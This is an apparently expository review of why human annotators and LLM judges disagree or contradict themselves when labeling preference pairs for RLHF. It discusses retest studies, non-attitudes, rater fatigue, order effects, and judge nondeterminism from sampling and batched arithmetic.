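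LLM judges also tended to pick a winner when annotators disagreed. One picked a winner in 76% of the MultiPref pairs that annotators strongly disputed, 73% of the pairs with an agreed winner, and 43% of the pairs that annotators agreed were ties. When annotators disagreed about whether to comply with a request, a judge preferred the compliant response 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time. Developers who use such a judge to label disputed pairs will get labels that consistently favor one side of the disagreement.

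### The pair, the person or the question

Disagreement could come from the pairs, the people who label them or the way developers ask for the labels. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tried to separate these causes by having the same people judge the same responses in two formats. They took 720 pairs from HH-RLHF, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness, and assigned each pair to two of 33 graduate students in computer science. At separate times, the students chose between the two responses and rated each one from 1 to 5. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined.

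Two students gave the same verdict on 59% of pairs when they chose directly, and on 54% when preferences were inferred from ratings. If "no preference" counts as compatible with any verdict, agreement rises to 81% for direct choices and 86% for ratings. The kappas were 0.40 and 0.38 respectively, so comparing responses was not clearly more reliable than rating them, although it is commonly believed to be.

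However, the students disagreed about different items in the two formats. Dsouza and Kovatchev called an item ambiguous if its two labels were at least 3 points apart. The overlap between the two sets of ambiguous items was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with roughly 0.1 to 0.15 expected by chance. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that very few items are ambiguous under all conditions, and that disagreement depends mostly on the format and who does the labeling.

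This result counts against the idea that disputes come from fixed tastes. The same two students judged each pair in both formats, so if one liked long answers and the other disliked them, they should have disagreed in both. But a student's verdicts in the two formats matched only 60% of the time, about as often as two different students' verdicts within one format. Still, two labels are weak evidence that an item is ambiguous, because a small change in either can move the item across the 3-point cutoff.

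Other studies attribute more of the disagreement to the pair itself. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) used three LLM judges to compare grammatical corrections, then showed 100 of the pairs to four people. The people agreed with each other more on pairs where the judges had been unanimous than on pairs where they had split two to one, so the split pairs were harder for both people and models. In contrast, Dsouza and Kovatchev found almost no overlap between the items that divided people and those that divided models, but their models were small, with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

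Comparing may have an advantage over rating for some subjects. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgments, found that each annotator's ranking correlated more strongly with the group's when people compared pairs (0.78 to 0.92) than when they rated items singly (0.71 to 0.87). One reason was that people used the rating scale very differently. Some gave the highest or lowest score 10% of the time, and others did so 81% of the time.

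### The case against calling it noise

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) defines disagreement as noise if it comes from inattention, unclear guidelines or other mistakes that hide the true label, and as signal if the task requires annotators to draw on their own beliefs and experience. Most labeling tasks involve some of both.

The argument that disagreement over preference pairs is mostly signal can be put in three steps:

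1. People have stable tastes, and these differ.
2. Many prompts leave open which taste a response should suit.
3. For such prompts neither label is the correct one, so a dissenting label isn't an error.

Stable differences in taste may not explain most disagreements between annotators. To show that they do, researchers would need people to repeat their choices, but in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) people made the same choice again after three days in only 68% of comparisons. A result from an early assistant project also points towards random error. Anthropic's largest reward model was trained only on crowdworkers' choices, yet it agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. This would happen if training averaged out some of the crowdworkers' random mistakes.

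OpenAI divided its InstructGPT labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of the four training groups 72.4% of the time and those of the remaining group 69.6% of the time. If the groups' preferences had been very different, the drop should have been larger. But each group contained around eight people, so strong individual preferences could have cancelled out within it.

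The second step is easier to accept. A user who asks a model to pretend to be a database server hasn't said whether to describe one or act like one, and both responses in the table are reasonable attempts. A developer can remove some of this ambiguity with instructions. NVIDIA told its annotators to judge substance over style, and *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports that only 5.9% of their written justifications mentioned style. But that count put length in a separate category, and annotators who like a response for its style may well explain their choice in terms of substance.

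Whether the conclusion follows depends on which standard from the first section applies. Two opposite labels can both accurately record what each annotator liked. But if labels are supposed to reflect what most users would like, or a rule the developer wrote, one may be wrong even though both annotators reported their tastes faithfully.

Some disagreements also clearly arise because an annotator missed an error. Errors in the responses played a part in 14% of the diverging pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. When only one of two annotators notices that a response uses the wrong method, their labels can differ even if their preferences are the same. Anthropic's crowdworkers often preferred responses with broken web links, which they probably wouldn't have done if they had clicked on them.

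The 95% agreement among Stiennon's researchers after discussion also fits this objection, since discussion would have changed little if they had been reporting fixed tastes. Discussion may have revealed details that one of them had overlooked, or settled how to weigh accuracy against coverage. It may also have led the less confident person to give in, in which case the higher agreement would not mean better labels.

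### Whose judgment the labels stand for

A developer may also want one standard, and may be entitled to it. The three roles that Coyne distinguishes are useful here because each implies a different way to treat the same disagreement. One example is the request for ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government, which one response refused and the other answered enthusiastically.

If annotators are meant to apply the designers' judgment, the correct label is the one the designers would choose. An annotator who picks the other response has made an error, and the designers can overrule any label they disagree with. It then makes sense to measure agreement, check labels against the designers' own, and stop using annotators whose labels differ too much from them.

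If annotators supply evidence, how to treat their disagreement depends on what the evidence is about. On a factual question, such as whether the ideas would help a real attacker, a majority of independent and reasonably competent people is more reliable than one person. But when developers ask what the community finds acceptable, the split in opinion is part of what they are trying to measure. Coyne argues that they should then keep the percentage, because recording a 60–40 vote as a win for one side discards that information.

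If annotators have the authority to decide what the model should do, they resemble a small legislature. A majority can settle the question because the annotators fairly represent the public, and the minority hasn't made a mistake. Removing annotators who disagree with the designers would defeat the purpose of giving annotators this authority.

Coyne places OpenAI's summaries and InstructGPT in the first role. OpenAI generally rejected InstructGPT applicants who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time. In its 2022 project, Anthropic mostly treated annotators as evidence, letting them interpret "helpful" for themselves and hoping for the wisdom of the crowd. Part of the difference between Anthropic's 63% agreement rate and OpenAI's 73% to 77% may therefore reflect what each company asked for rather than the quality of the labels.

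Many projects never tell annotators which role they have. InstructGPT's instructions asked them to make sure responses were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne points out that an annotator could read this as a request to apply company policy, apply community standards or give a personal opinion, and suggests that such confusion partly explains low agreement. He recommends splitting the task into separate questions and choosing a role for each.

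Some evidence suggests that annotators agree more when they judge each quality separately. *Safe RLHF* (2023) asked crowdworkers which response was more helpful and, separately, which was safer. Agreement was 69.0% on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, but only 61.7% in a comparable round of labeling that asked for a single overall preference. People can agree that one response is more helpful and the other safer, and still disagree about which matters more. Asking separate questions leaves that decision to the developer.

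### Two kinds of even split

When half of the annotators choose A and half choose B, either nobody can tell the responses apart or two groups strongly prefer different responses. The roast pork example in the previous section showed how pooling can make the second situation look like the first. The table below compares the two situations under the Bradley-Terry model. In the first, every annotator sees a gap of zero between the responses. In the second, half see a gap of 3 in favour of A and half see a gap of 3 in favour of B. The last row uses the Rao-Kupper model, which allows ties, with θ at 2.

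| | Nobody can tell | Two opposed groups |
|---|---|---|
| Votes for A | 50% | 50% |
| Two random annotators agree | 50% | 50% |
| One annotator repeats the same choice | 50% | 91% |
| Annotators report a tie, if allowed | 33% | 7% |

The usual statistics can't distinguish the two columns. In both, percentage agreement is 50%, kappa is zero, and a Bradley-Terry model fitted to many such votes would estimate the gap as zero. Repeated judgments, ties and ratings of preference strength do distinguish them, but developers who reduce each comparison to a single forced choice collect none of these.

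If annotators disagree because they can't tell two responses apart, either response will do, and a wrong label does little harm in training unless the model learns to exaggerate the difference. If they disagree because they have different preferences, a model that learns to prefer one response will regularly disappoint some users. The model might do better to ask what the user wants.

Annotators disagree when both replies are reasonable and they have trouble choosing, but also when they have strong opposing preferences. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) ran a pilot in which annotators compared how reasonable two replies were. The annotators struggled to rank the replies consistently when both made sense in the conversation. The researchers decided that forcing a comparison only added noise, and asked whether each reply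 was reasonable instead. Strong divisions are also common. Zhang and colleagues found that 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs had annotators with a significant preference on each side.

Offering a tie option helps less than the table suggests, because people differ in how readily they use it. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, individual annotators declared ties in 0% to 25.7% of comparisons, and those who declared the most ties agreed least with the group. In *Social Arena*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave annotators separate labels for "both good" and "both poor", which at least records why someone declined to choose. They took the majority vote of at least three annotators and discarded samples on which all three disagreed. Under this rule, two votes for A and one for B count as a win for A, however strongly the third annotator preferred B.

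Finding opposed groups takes more annotators than most datasets have. Five people drawn at random would split three to two about 62% of the time in either column of the table. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) notes that many datasets have only three to five annotators per item, too few to compare subgroups. Pooling many items doesn't necessarily solve this. If younger annotators prefer the blunter response on one prompt and the gentler one on the next, while older annotators do the reverse, the differences can cancel out and make the groups look identical. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) warns of the opposite error, since a few annotators who stray far from the majority can make an item look polarized when it isn't.

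## Annotators who contradict themselves

An annotator is inconsistent if they pick response A on Monday and response B from the same pair on Thursday. Researchers measure this with a test-retest design, in which annotators judge a set of pairs, wait long enough to forget their answers, and then judge the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. A lasting preference, such as one for long answers, should affect both judgments in the same way, so it can't explain the labels that change. The remaining causes are random error, a shift in how the person judges, and a real change of mind.

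Retesting annotators can separate these causes from lasting differences between people. In *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), different people's ratings of the same images correlated at about 0.67. When annotators rated images again five months later, their new ratings correlated with their earlier ones at 0.79. If these correlations represent shares of variance, about 33% of the variation in ratings was not shared between people. About 21 of those 33 percentage points came from variation in the same person's ratings, which leaves about 12 for lasting differences between people.

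A retest can't detect errors that an annotator repeats. Someone who always picks the longer response will agree with themselves perfectly. The methodologist Klaus Krippendorff therefore distinguished stability over time from agreement with other people and from accuracy, as *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) explains. Labeling items again also takes time and money, and the extra work can make annotators careless or tired. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) argue that projects should measure self-agreement alongside agreement between people, but they found that few report it.

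### The same pairs three days later

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* includes one of the few retests on preference pairs. Participants compared two responses to a query from their own ChatGPT history, one that a model had written with access to personal details about them and one it had written without. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 stored pairs again and made the same choice 68% of the time.

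| First answer | Same response preferred again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

The participants were judging answers to their own questions, so they didn't have to guess what another user wanted. An LLM had also selected the pairs for substantial differences between the responses, though two responses can differ a lot and still be equally good. Participants still failed to repeat more than a quarter of the choices they had marked "much better".

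The 68% figure fits two different accounts of where the error lies. If each person had a usual choice for every pair and departed from it 20% of the time, the two sessions would match in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases, and every label would be a little unreliable. The rate would also be 68% if people were completely stable on 36% of the pairs and chose at random on the other 64%. All of the inconsistency would then come from pairs that were too close for the person to call.

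The lower rate for slight preferences suggests that close pairs account for more of the inconsistency. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a repeat rate of 58.6% corresponds to a gap of about 0.9, and 73.9% to a gap of about 1.7. These conversions treat every failure to repeat a choice as a reversal, but participants could also answer "about the same" in the second session. Some of the 24 failures may have been ties, so the true gaps could be larger.

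With only 29 slight preferences, the 95% confidence interval for their repeat rate is wide, running from about 41% to 74%. Three more repeated choices would have raised the rate to 69%. If strength of preference made no difference, a contrast this large between the two groups would appear roughly one time in six. That calculation also assumes that the 75 comparisons are independent, but one erratic participant among the ten could account for many of the changes. The result is in the direction the gap model predicts, but it is weak evidence on its own.

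The researchers nevertheless used it to drop the slight preferences, and developed their reward model on 291 pairs with a "much better" verdict. The model predicted 72.8% of these choices, which they describe as approaching the 73.9% repeat rate.

However, a model's accuracy can exceed the repeat rate, because the repeat rate counts the annotator's errors in both sessions, whereas accuracy is measured against only one. If people depart from their usual choice equally often on every pair, a model that always predicted the usual choice would be right about 85% of the time. If they instead choose at random on some pairs and consistently on the rest, the highest possible accuracy would be 74%.

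### Opinions formed on the spot

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found similar instability in survey responses. People's answers to some political questions correlated only weakly with their own answers to the same questions at another time. He concluded that many respondents were giving non-attitudes, which are answers to questions on which they had no opinion.

Psychologists have argued that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed in 1971 that someone may choose one gamble over another and then put a higher price on the one they rejected. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that people choose differently when told of a 90% survival rate than when told of a 10% death rate. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply this research to RLHF and argue that developers should check whether a label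 reflects a preference at all before deciding how to combine it with others.

The researchers looked for inconsistent ratings in two datasets. PRISM contains people's scores for chatbot replies, and PluriHarms contains ratings of how harmful a prompt is, from 0 to 100. The researchers searched for similar prompts that the same person had rated, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the ratings differed by 15 points or more. On this measure, 20% of the PRISM comparisons and 36% of the PluriHarms comparisons were inconsistent.

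Both figures are poor measures of how often people contradict themselves. In PRISM, the researchers matched prompts but not replies. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent cases involved identical replies. In the other 71, the annotator scored two different answers, which may have deserved different scores. The paper gives a second PRISM rate of 55%, from a much larger set of comparisons at the same stated similarity threshold. In PluriHarms, the 673 comparisons came from seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers judged that the prompts in four of those pairs differed in harmfulness.

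### Forty-four contradictions

The strongest evidence from PRISM comes from 44 cases in which a person rated the same reply to the same prompt, from the same model, at least 15 points apart. The average difference was 35 points. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these cases into four types and would treat each type differently in training.

| Type | Cases | Example | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
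| Non-attitude: the person has no preference | 25 | A standard reply to "Hello", rated 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference: the judgment depends on what stands out at the time | 14 | A neutral reply on whether Kanye is a good role model, rated 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact: the person misread or misunderstood the task | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's prompt, rated 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
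| Genuine preference: the person has a real view, though not a settled one | 1 | A reply that agreed with a statement about insurrection, rated 63 and 85 | Use it for training |

The researchers selected the 44 cases in the table because the scores differed. This left out anyone who gave the same reply the same score twice, so the table doesn't show that genuine preferences are rare and can't show how often people contradict themselves.

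The classification also depends on the researchers' judgment about what an annotator could plausibly care about. All 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, were classified as non-attitudes. The researchers present this as evidence for the scheme, but generic content was one of the signs they used to identify non-attitudes. They also acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can produce identical scores.

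An annotator in a generous mood may score every reply 20 points higher than usual. Their ratings would then look inconsistent, but they would still prefer the same reply in each pair. Their preference could change if the score of only one reply changed. If the neutral reply about Kanye had been compared with one that always scored 70, it would have been preferred at 87 and rejected at 54. When two replies have close scores, a much smaller change would be enough to reverse the preference.

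Constructed preferences aren't necessarily errors either, because judgments fluctuate in Thurstone's model too. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that if an annotator chooses A over B in 75% of contexts, developers can reasonably train on that as a weak preference. They worry that a non-attitude can look the same in the data, and that some fluctuations depend on features a model shouldn't learn, such as wording.

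### Different words for the same request

In three of the seven prompt pairs in PluriHarms, the researchers judged that both prompts asked for the same thing in different words. Annotators' harm ratings for the two versions differed by more than 15 points in 29% of these comparisons, and by more than 30 points in 17%. One annotator rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100, and a rewording of it 0.

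The three pairs show different kinds of error:

- For two questions about reverse-engineering software, 22% of annotators gave ratings more than 30 points apart. But the average ratings were 48.2 and 49.3, so the individual differences almost cancelled out.
- For the two reactor requests, 24% of annotators gave ratings more than 30 points apart, and the averages were 79.6 and 64.7. Here the wording shifted the group as a whole.
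- For two questions about executives at Goldman Sachs, only 5% of annotators gave ratings that far apart, and both averages were 6.2.

The reactor example is therefore the paper's best evidence that wording causes systematic bias, though it is a single pair of prompts. The two requests are also arguably not quite equivalent, since one mentions ignoring alarms and the other mentions suppressing an automatic shutdown.

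In the four pairs whose prompts differed in harmfulness, annotators rated the more harmful prompt at least 15 points lower in about 8% of comparisons. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret these reversals as non-attitudes, but a single researcher decided which prompt in each pair was more harmful.

### What happens when inconsistent annotators are removed

When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the more inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the annotators rated harm 13 points higher on average than the other half. Removing one of two equal halves would raise the overall average by only about half that much, although the paper describes the difference as a 13-point shift from filtering.

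For this result, the researchers sorted prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, instead of comparing repeated judgments. They divided this by the variation in random sets of the same person's ratings. A ratio near 1 means the person's ratings vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts.

An annotator can get a high ratio by making sensible distinctions. PluriHarms has one question about the college education of a bank's chief executive and another about the personal details a named school records about its pupils. If both count as privacy, an annotator who finds the first harmless and the second worrying will look less consistent than one who gives both a high rating. The same effect could explain part of the link between consistency and severity, because an annotator who rates nearly everything in a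 theme as harmful will vary little within it.

Inconsistency cannot explain every changed verdict. In a simulation that drew five annotators per prompt, 17 verdicts changed when only the more consistent half of annotators could vote, compared with 11 for the less consistent half. Removing a random half would also change some verdicts that were close to the cutoff. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question whether this kind of filtering improves a reward model.

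### Inattention or no opinion

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention alone doesn't explain these contradictions, because they persist among annotators who pass attention checks and judge unambiguous items consistently. They add that inconsistency varies with the wording and type of content, which wouldn't happen if it were purely random.

This reply is stronger for the reactor request than for the greetings and thanks. Carelessness alone wouldn't give one version of the reactor request a higher average rating, unless careless readers all reacted to the same alarming words. But a bored annotator might well stop reading at greetings and thanks, and passing an attention check doesn't prove that someone stayed attentive throughout. Inattention explains the scores in those cases at least as well as the absence of an opinion does.

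Another objection is that existing methods can already handle this kind of error. A Bradley-Terry model can estimate each annotator's reliability separately, and more elaborate versions can allow for differences between items. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that such models could be useful, but object that a single noise model would treat uninformative labels and labels that depend on the wording as differing only in degree, when the first should be removed and the second call for rewriting the question. They add that the errors lean towards more permissive harm ratings, which ordinary noise models don't account for.

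The argument about different remedies is convincing if developers can tell the types apart. The argument about direction is weaker because it relies on variation within themes, not on people changing their answers.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend finding inconsistent annotators by repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. If five people label 2,000 items each at $0.50 per label, repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. They suggest at least 15 to 20 repeats per person, but that is only enough to catch extreme cases. If someone gives the same label 68% of the time, an estimate from 20 repeats has a standard error of about 10 points, so they could easily be mistaken for someone at 80%. The 100 repeats per person in the budget example would reduce the standard error to about 5 points.

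In the PluriHarms data, age, education, politics and other personal characteristics explained almost none of the variation in how inconsistent annotators were, so screening people by background would do little to filter out the inconsistent ones.

### Fatigue and drift

An annotator's standards may also change during a project. Sentiment labels on tweets provide some indirect evidence for this. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) compared annotators who had labeled the same tweet at different times. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.98 when everyone labeled a tweet within a minute of each other, 0.80 when the labels were between a minute and a day apart, and 0.65 when they were more than a day apart.

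These figures compare different people, so they don't show that any one person's standards drifted. Annotators also spread their work over more days in later batches, when academic pressure was higher, so the delay may be a proxy for fatigue or rushed work. The 0.98 is so high that people who worked at the same time may sometimes have conferred.

*How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) is better suited to the question because each person's judgments can be compared directly, using labels they gave the same texts before and after the main task. Even then, a changed label could mean that the annotator had learned to do the task better.

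In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose that annotators under prolonged strain may come to prefer responses that offer immediate comfort and validation. The strain could come from distressing prompts in the preference task or from other work, such as content moderation.

Their model shows how such a shift would enter training. Suppose a fifth of labels come from people under strain, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting response. Its share of votes then rises by 0.2 × 15 = 3 points. For an evenly matched pair, the share goes from 50% to 53%, and a Bradley-Terry reward model would learn a reward gap of 0.12 instead of zero.

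Reinforcement learning could make the effect larger. In the ideal case, it multiplies the odds of the comforting response by e^(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. With λ at 0.1, the odds would more than triple. Collecting more labels under the same conditions wouldn't help, as with any shared shift.

All these numbers are illustrative. The evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer no direct evidence that strain has changed preference labels. They propose looking for preferences that drift within a working session or as the share of distressing prompts rises, after accounting for changes in topic, model and instructions. A retest could miss the effect if the annotator was under the same strain both times.

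### The order in which people see responses

People may also favour a response because of when they encounter it, which Bradley's model of taste tests allowed for. People can only listen to one recording at a time, so when Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) collected ratings of spoken responses, they varied which recording came first to balance out any advantage from the order across participants.

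Balancing the order of two responses keeps either one from consistently benefiting from its position, but individual labels can still be wrong. If the responses are nearly equal and everyone prefers whichever comes first, half the annotators will choose each one, and the effect of order will look like random error or a difference in taste.

A retest can reveal a bias toward the first or second response only if it changes their order. An annotator who always picks the first response will appear consistent if the order stays the same, but will contradict themselves on every pair if it is reversed. Comparing how often annotators repeat their choices with and without a swap would separate the effect of order from other inconsistency.

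### Annotators who use AI

Some labels credited to human annotators may come from a language model. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, cites a 2023 study in which 33% to 46% of crowd workers used language models for writing tasks. That figure can't be applied directly to preference labels, because picking one of two responses takes less effort than writing, and the workers and tools have changed since then.

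Shvets suggests that unusual consistency could help identify such annotators. An expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven labels, such as "disruption" or "return". The expert did this three times, five weeks to ten months apart. The segment boundaries were fairly stable, with kappas of 0.47 to 0.73. Kappas for the labels were only 0.17 to 0.29, even though the expert had designed the labeling scheme.

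Three language models reproduced their own labels much better than the expert did, with kappas of 0.50 to 0.85, though their runs were close together in time. Shvets proposes that when a supposedly human annotator's labels are as stable as the segment boundaries, a model may have produced them. But the comparison includes only one person, and on one myth a model showed almost the same gap between boundaries and labels as the expert did. Preference pairs have no segment boundaries, so the check would have to be adapted for them.

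A high repeat rate is harder to interpret when annotators may be using AI. An annotator who gives every pair to the same language model may look more reliable than one who reads the responses carefully and sometimes changes their mind. A developer who kept only the most consistent annotators could therefore end up with a larger share of AI-generated labels.

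## LLM judges that change their verdict between runs

An LLM judge can pick response A, then pick response B when a developer sends exactly the same prompt again. The change comes from how language models generate text and from the computers that run them. Most explanations for human inconsistency don't apply, because the judge doesn't get tired or remember its first answer.

### Why identical input gives different verdicts

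A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible token, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. If a judge that answers with a single letter gives "A" a probability of 60% and "B" 40%, it will pick A in about 60% of runs.

A setting called temperature controls this randomness. At temperature T, the software raises the odds between two tokens to the power 1/T. The odds of A over B here are 60/40, or 1.5, and temperature 1 leaves them unchanged. At temperature 0.5 they rise to 2.25, so the judge picks A 69% of the time. At temperature 0.1, it picks A 98% of the time. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most likely token.

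Many judges write an explanation before their verdict, which adds more points where chance can change the verdict. If a judge happens to begin by pointing out a small mistake in response A, the rest of its explanation may favor B.

Temperature 0 removes the random draw, but verdicts can still change because computers round numbers, so the order of addition can change a total. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains how. For example, a computer that keeps only three significant digits can get two different totals for 1,230 + 4 + 4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 1,234 to 1,230, and adding the second 4 gives 1,230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,238, which rounds to 1,240.

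Servers process requests from many users in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which a server adds numbers. Other users' traffic can therefore change the last digits of a judge's probabilities. This changes the chosen token only when the top two are almost equally likely, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) notes, but a long explanation has many tokens where that can happen.

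Thinking Machines Lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", and the texts diverged further from there.

Fixing the random seed makes the draws repeatable but doesn't affect the rounding, according to *The Token Not Taken* (2026). When Thinking Machines Lab used software that always adds in the same order, all 1,000 answers were identical. That software took about 60% longer in a speed test, while LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34%. Developers who run their own judge can therefore make it repeatable, but those who use a commercial service depend on the provider to do so.

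### Counting the flips

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) measures inconsistency with a flip rate, the share of runs that don't give the most common verdict:

flip rate = 1 − max(n_A, n_B, n_tie) / N,

where N is the number of runs and the n's count each verdict. If a judge compares the two goldfish poems 50 times and returns 40 verdicts for the couplets, 8 for the looser poem and 2 ties, its flip rate is 1 − 40/50 = 20%.

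Other researchers use "flip rate" for the probability that two runs disagree. Fifty runs split 40, 8 and 2 among three verdicts form 1,225 pairs, of which 40 × 8 + 40 × 2 + 8 × 2 = 416 disagree, so the flip rate is 34%. This second measure is the one to compare with human retests, such as the one in which people changed 32% of their choices after three days.

### Fifty runs on 29 close pairs

Yagubyan wrote 29 questions in ten categories, including coding, mathematics and ethics, and chose pairs of responses that were close in quality. In each pair, one response came from GPT-4o-mini, whose responses scored 9.3 out of 10 on average, and the other from GPT-4o, whose responses averaged 9.4. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, judged each pair 50 times at temperature 1 and could declare a tie.

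The mean flip rate was 13.6%, with one judge at 13.3% and the other at 13.9%, though with only 29 questions the 95% confidence intervals run from about 8% to 20%. Each judge had a flip rate above 20% on 8 of the questions (28%).

Flip rates varied so much between questions that the average describes few of them. The judge gave the same verdict all 50 times in 25 of the 58 combinations of judge and question, while GPT-4.1-mini had a flip rate of 56% on one reasoning question. Yagubyan calls this worse than an even split, but an even split among the three possible verdicts would give a rate of 67%. The judge's most common verdict on that question was a tie, in 22 of 50 runs, which is reasonable when the two answers are close.

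These flip rates can reflect position bias as well as sampling randomness, because Yagubyan also shuffled which response came first. A deterministic judge that always picked the first response would choose each of the two about half the time and have a flip rate near 50%.

The paper also uses "A" both for one particular response and for whichever response came first. If the counts are by position, a judge that always preferred the same response would appear to change its verdict constantly. The counts are more likely by response, because GPT-4.1-mini returned A in all 50 runs on some questions and B in all 50 on others.

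At temperature 0, with ten runs per question, the mean flip rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Sampling therefore seems to cause most of GPT-4o-mini's flips. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to batching and rounding, but doesn't report fixing the response order in this test. One question still had a flip rate of 50%, which a judge choosing by position would produce.

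### The same question in different words

Rewording the judge's instructions can also change its verdict. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that equivalent instructions produce systematically different judgments, and that developers can't predict which way the judgments will differ.

Yagubyan tested two prompts on ten of the questions, with 20 runs per prompt for each judge. One began "You are an impartial judge", and the other asked for "a fair and unbiased evaluator". The majority verdict changed between prompts in 5 of 20 cases. The prompts weren't quite equivalent, since only the second told the judge to think step by step.

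*JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of sensitivity, notes that some of the disagreement between two prompt wordings is the judge's run-to-run noise. If a judge splits 55–45 on a pair, two sets of 20 runs with the same prompt would yield different majorities 44% of the time, but most pairs aren't that close. Given the flip rates in Yagubyan's main experiment, chance alone would change about 7% of majorities, or one or two in 20. The five observed changes are noticeably more than that, so the change of prompt probably had a real effect, although ten questions are too few to say how large it is.

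The effect of a prompt's wording can look like either systematic or random error. If a developer uses one prompt for a whole dataset, the wording's effect on each pair remains however many times the judge is run. If the wording varies between runs, the same effect looks like random inconsistency.

### Judges from other providers

Several studies in 2026 repeated judgments with models from other companies, mostly at temperature 0 and on pairs that the researchers hadn't selected for closeness. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran one Gemini judge and three Claude judges ten times on each comparison. The comparisons, taken from Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2, set answers from ten models against a fixed reference answer. The reference always came first, so changes of order can't explain why verdicts changed between runs.

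| Judge, temperature 0 | Two runs disagree, Arena-Hard | Two runs disagree, AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.9% | 5.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 9.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.6% | Not completed |

Gemini's 4.9% would be about 3.5% on Yagubyan's measure, between the two OpenAI judges' rates at temperature 0. As in Yagubyan's data, all the flips came from a minority of pairs. Gemini gave the same verdict in all ten runs on 87.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons. On the rest, two runs gave different verdicts about 40% of the time. For the other judges, this rate was 34% to 40% on the pairs where their verdicts changed, so the judges differed mainly in how many pairs received inconsistent verdicts.

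Ayyagari didn't prevent the provider from returning stored answers to repeated requests. Stored answers would make a judge look steadier than it is, and could account for some of Haiku's apparent stability. All four judges ran on Google's cloud platform, and Ayyagari didn't isolate the cause of the flips.

In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), Norman, Rivera and Hughes tested models from nine providers with response caching turned off. On a scale where 1 means perfect repeatability, the 16 judges with repeated runs on both benchmarks had an average reliability of 0.943 on MT-Bench and 0.911 on the harder JudgeBench. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026), 12 judge models repeated whole sets of judgments five times, and agreement between runs never fell below 95.5%. The small model Gemma 2 9B was more consistent than GPT-4o.

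These results confirm that models from companies other than OpenAI also flip at temperature 0. They don't replicate Yagubyan's 13.6%, which came from close pairs at temperature 1. Norman and colleagues cite earlier work in which judges repeated more than 95% of their verdicts at temperature 0 but as few as 70% at temperature 1. None of the three studies shows how often judges released after March 2026 change their verdicts.

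### When two judges disagree

Agreement between judge models is separate from the flip rate. Yagubyan found that the majority verdicts of the two OpenAI judges matched on 22 of 29 questions (76%), with a kappa of 0.51. In three of the seven mismatches, GPT-4.1-mini called a tie where GPT-4o-mini picked a winner.

The judges mostly disagreed with each other on questions where their own verdicts also changed between runs. Their average flip rate was 27% on the seven questions where they disagreed and 9% on the others. But on one question, GPT-4o-mini chose A in all 50 runs while GPT-4.1-mini chose B in 45 of 50. Random error can't explain that disagreement, and more runs wouldn't resolve it.

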